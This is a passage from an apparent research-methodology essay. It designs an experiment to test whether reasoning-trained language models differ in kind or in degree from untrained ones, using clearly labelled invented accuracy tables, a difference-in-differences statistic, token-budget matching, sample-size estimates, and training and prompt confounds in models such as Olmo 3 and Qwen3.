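The accuracies in this table are invented to show how the analysis works. All except those for direct answers represent results at 2,000 tokens per problem.

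| Condition | Before the answer | Untrained model (invented) | Trained model (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The model writes nothing | 20% | 24% |
| Plain text | A prompt asks for steps in the visible answer | 38% | 60% |
| Forced scratchpad | The model must write a free-text note, and the tool returns "saved" | 40% | 62% |
| Native reasoning | The model writes in the channel it practised in training | Not available | 70% |
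| Interpreter | The model writes programs and reads their output | 55% | 78% |

Competition problems newer than the training data are scarce, since the AIME produces only 30 a year, but a program can generate as many new problems as the experiment needs. Zhang and colleagues used a generator for their word problems that can set the number of operations in each one. Another program could write refund policies with chains of 4, 8, 16 or 32 exceptions to exceptions. To rule out lucky guesses, the model should name the clause that settles the claim.

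Grading the problems by length also lets supporters of a difference in kind specify in advance where they expect the gap to persist, such as on policies with at least 16 chained exceptions. If they instead picked the problems with the largest gap after seeing the results, they would find a gap even in pure noise.

### Matching the tokens that models actually use

Giving both models the same token limit does not make them use the same number of tokens. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a comparison of prompting techniques, models at a medium setting used 7% to 20% of the reasoning tokens they were allowed. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 limits of 32,000 and 4,000 thinking tokens per request. While writing its initial programs, the model used a median of 17,800 thinking tokens per session with the larger limit and 18,600 with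 the smaller one.

Limits that are too tight cause the opposite problem. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) compared 77 pairs of settings with reasoning on and off. In 16 pairs, the reasoning run ended because it reached the 8,192-token limit, not because the model answered wrongly, so the score was only a lower bound on what the model could do. Ten of the 16 still had not clearly failed at four times that limit.

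The experiment should therefore count every token the model generates, including those that wrap tool calls, and require an answer when the token budget runs out. An untrained model may finish its note after 600 tokens. Forcing it to continue could make the answer worse, but stopping there would leave most of its budget unused. The researchers could let it use the remaining tokens for more attempts and take a majority vote, or they could prompt it to write one longer note. They need to try both on the practice problems and use whichever works better, because repeated attempts don't provide a longer chain of dependent steps.

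### The main statistic

Let a(m, c) be the accuracy of model m in condition c. R is the trained model and U the untrained one, and the conditions are the scratchpad and the direct answer. The main statistic is the scratchpad's gain in the trained model minus its gain in the untrained one:

Δ = [a(R, scratchpad) − a(R, direct)] − [a(U, scratchpad) − a(U, direct)].

With the invented numbers, the scratchpad adds 38 points to the trained model's score (62 − 24) and 20 to the untrained model's (40 − 20). The difference, Δ, is 18 points, which means the trained model makes better use of the same tool.

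Rearranging the formula shows how Δ relates to the two hypotheses:

gap with the scratchpad = gap in direct answers + Δ.

Here, that is 22 = 4 + 18. A positive Δ at one budget doesn't favour either hypothesis, since both allow the trained model to use a short note better. The two hypotheses differ in what should happen as the budget grows. The numbers below are also invented.

| Tokens per problem | Gap if degree is right | Δ | Gap if kind is right | Δ |
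|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 22 | 18 | 22 | 18 |
| 8,000 | 10 | 6 | 19 | 15 |
| 32,000 | 1 | −3 | 19 | 15 |

If the models differ only in degree, Δ ends up near −4, which cancels the gap in direct answers. If they differ in kind, Δ stays well above −4.

The other conditions help explain a gap between the models. In the first invented table, the scratchpad beats plain text by two points in both models, so nearly all of its benefit comes from writing steps rather than from the tool. With the interpreter, the models are still 23 points apart, so inaccurate calculation is not the untrained model's main weakness. If the interpreter had closed the gap, unreliable calculation would be the likely cause.

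### What a large gap would leave undecided

If the gap is still 19 points at 32,000 tokens, the hypothesis of a difference in kind will have passed its test, but some explanations in terms of degree will remain.

The untrained model may lack practice with the scratchpad more than it lacks the ability to reason. The trained model's results give some idea of how much the channel matters. In the first invented table, it scores 70% with native reasoning and 62% with the scratchpad, so changing the channel lowers its score by eight points. The 22 points between that 62% and the untrained model's 40% come from changing the weights, though some of them may also reflect the channel, because an unfamiliar channel could hurt the untrained model more than the trained one.

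A gap in accuracy also doesn't show that the untrained model can never solve the problems it fails. Researchers could give both models another 1,000 attempts at those problems and compare pass@k, the share solved at least once in k attempts. If the untrained model solves most of them occasionally, training has mainly made success more reliable. The difference would then be one of kind under the transfer test and of degree under the reach test.

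The result also wouldn't identify which part of the training mattered. If the trained model imitated worked solutions before reinforcement learning, either stage could have produced the gap. Someone could always object that a better scratchpad or a budget of a million tokens would have closed the gap. That objection is reasonable once, but whoever makes it should specify the scratchpad and the budget so that others can test it.

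### How many problems the experiment needs

If a model solves a proportion p of n randomly chosen problems, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.433 and n = 30, the standard error is 0.09, or nine percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 61%. The formula treats each problem as one that the model either solves or doesn't. Repeated attempts reduce the error if the model solves some problems only part of the time, but they cannot remove the part that comes from the choice of these 30 problems.

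A test of 30 problems can't separate GPT-4.1 with cognitive tools (43.3%) from o1-preview (44.6%), because their scores differ by less than half a problem. If each model were tested on a separate set of problems, each set would need about 23,000 problems to give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.3 percentage points.

Testing both models on the same problems usually makes a difference much easier to detect, though a small test can still miss a real one. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 with thinking on and off on questions from the US law school admission test. On 77 questions, thinking raised accuracy by 5.2 points because four answers changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way. Four changes would all go in the same direction 12.5% of the time by chance. On 1,037 questions, the gain was smaller, at 3.4 points, but chance would produce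 a gain that large less than 0.1% of the time.

Δ needs more problems than a simple gap because it combines four accuracies, each with its own error. With the invented accuracies and independent results, the standard error of Δ on 30 problems would be more than 16 points, almost as large as Δ itself. For an 80% chance of detecting Δ, the number of problems is roughly

n = (2.8 × 0.90 / Δ)²,

where 0.90 is the standard deviation of the four combined results on a single problem. That gives about 200 problems for a Δ of 18 points and 2,500 for one of five points.

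Showing that a gap has closed takes even more problems. A small experiment might find no significant gap only because it is too imprecise to detect one. If both models have the same true solve rate of about 60%, the experiment needs about 5,600 problems to give the degree hypothesis an 80% chance of passing the three-point test. At 32,000 tokens per problem, that is about 180 million tokens per model, which is feasible for a small open model.

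### Confounds in the weights

A model with its reasoning switched off is still a trained model, and it may still reason in its answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote visible inferences in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions with thinking disabled. Strict instructions to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time across five models and lowered their accuracy by about 15 points. Because a prompt is not enough to create the direct-answer condition, a program should write the opening of each answer and leave the model room only for the result.

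Models sold as non-reasoning may also have been trained on reasoning traces. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this unusually well for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the training data is public. After ordinary pretraining, the base models were trained on another 100 billion tokens in a stage called midtraining. About 8.3 billion of those tokens were reasoning traces, many of them generated by reasoning models such as QwQ and Gemini. Every later Olmo 3 model inherits this training.

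Olmo 3 Instruct is an even less suitable control because it hardly qualifies as a model without reasoning training. Ettinger and colleagues describe it as a non-reasoning model, but they started its fine-tuning from a checkpoint that had already learned to write long reasoning. This raised its average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8, though its short answers show no sign of that earlier training. During the preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that followed, the 7-billion-parameter version's score on AIME 2024 rose from 6.7% to 44.3%.

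Olmo 3 Instruct may also have skills that its short answers don't show but that appear when it reasons in a scratchpad. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) gave several versions of a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model further instruction training, after which all of them stopped choosing to reason about mathematics problems. Forcing them to reason restored the accuracy of every version except the one that had trained longest on repeated solutions. If Olmo 3 Instruct did well when forced to use a scratchpad, the tool might only be reactivating reasoning that the model had learned earlier.

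### Confounds in the prompts and tools

Both models should get the same number of trial prompts on the practice problems, because using identical prompts for both may be unfair. Ettinger and colleagues found that simple prompts worked much better for their base model than templates with special reasoning markers, which were rare in its training data. Ebouky and colleagues did not give both models the same number of trial prompts in their test of cognitive tools.

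Prompt wording can change the measured difference between two models. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked six open models the same questions in five wordings. On questions about molecules, the difference in accuracy between two models typically varied by 17 points across wordings when the models had to call a tool through plain text, but by only two points when the researchers put the tool's report directly into the prompt. Much of the variation came from whether a wording led the model to call the tool at all. Forcing a call helped some models and not others. The main experiment should therefore use several wordings and report the results for each.

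Tool wrappers can also change how much a model writes and how well. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with tools that always returned "no information". On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 56% when it reasoned in plain text and 20% with these useless tools. Qwen3-8B, with its native reasoning off, fell only from 82% to 79%. A model that struggles with the format will seem to gain little from a scratchpad, and this will show up in Δ as a difference in reasoning. Measuring how often each model writes a valid call and how long its notes are would help detect this. Prior training on tool use matters too. Olmo 3 Instruct had about 228,000 examples of it in its fine-tuning data, while a base model has had no such practice.

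### Open models that allow the test

| Pair | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B base and RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning is the only difference | The base model has seen reasoning traces and has not learned to call tools |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Think | Both follow instructions | Instruct comes from a reasoning checkpoint |
| Qwen3 Instruct and Thinking | Each has its own weights | Separate weights do not show that Instruct had no reasoning training |

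The best existing pair is Olmo 3 7B and its RL-Zero version, which Ettinger and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. To check for leaked test problems, they also trained the base model with random rewards, which can improve scores by bringing out memorised answers. Scores did not improve. Since RL-Zero learned to reason from a simple prompt with no special markers, its native reasoning would be very similar to its reasoning in the plain-text condition. The base model would need a few worked examples in its prompt to use the scratchpad, and RL-Zero should get the same ones.

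*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) reports that Qwen first released Qwen3 as a hybrid, then released separate Instruct and Thinking versions in July 2025. Before using these as a pair, researchers would need to know Qwen's training history to confirm that the Instruct versions had no reasoning training, because Olmo 3 shows that an Instruct model can descend from a reasoning checkpoint. For a second family, *Represented but misread* (2026) lists public checkpoints of Apertus 1.5 8B from before and after each stage of its later training, including reinforcement learning.

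A laboratory would have to build a cleaner untrained model. Using Olmo's public data and code, it could repeat midtraining without the reasoning traces, teach the resulting model to call tools, and then give only one copy reasoning training. A midtraining run for the 32-billion-parameter model took 512 graphics processors about a day and a half. Scaled down to seven billion parameters, that is about 4,000 processor-hours, or $8,000 at the hourly price Ettinger and colleagues assume. The later stages would cost extra.

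### Studies that have filled part of the design

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski have tested the most conditions, covering direct answers, plain-text reasoning, working tools, empty tools and forced calls, but they did not test native reasoning. Their mathematics results show why both models should come from one lineage. Empty tools are a rough stand-in for a scratchpad, because the model can write before answering but gets no information from the tool. Compared with direct answers, they added 46 points to Qwen3-8B, 5 to Llama-3.1-8B, 43 to Phi-4 and 62 to Gemma-3-12B. If Qwen3-8B were the trained model, subtracting the untrained model's gain would give a Δ of 41 points with Llama, 3 with Phi-4 and −16 with Gemma, so the conclusion would depend on which untrained model was chosen.

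Javadov and colleagues also filled several cells, but with only one set of weights at each model size.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, came closest to isolating reasoning training. They trained copies of Qwen2.5 base models on answers to identical prompts, written by one larger model with its reasoning either on or off. At 7 billion parameters, the copy trained on reasoning scored 66.3% on open-ended mathematics and the other copy scored 45.0%. However, the study used imitation rather than reinforcement learning and had no scratchpad condition. The control copy may also have picked up some of the larger model's methods, since that model had been trained to reason even though its reasoning was off.

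*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, comes closest to testing what happens as the budget grows. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct up to 256 attempts per problem, combined by methods such as majority voting, and it still did worse than a version of Llama 70B trained on R1's reasoning. They call this plateau a "reasoning floor" that non-reasoning models cannot escape at any budget. The kind hypothesis predicts this result, but most of the extra computation went into separate attempts rather than one longer chain of reasoning. One of the benchmarks, AIME, also had only 30 problems. The researchers credit reinforcement learning for the advantage, although the reasoning model in this comparison had learned by imitation.
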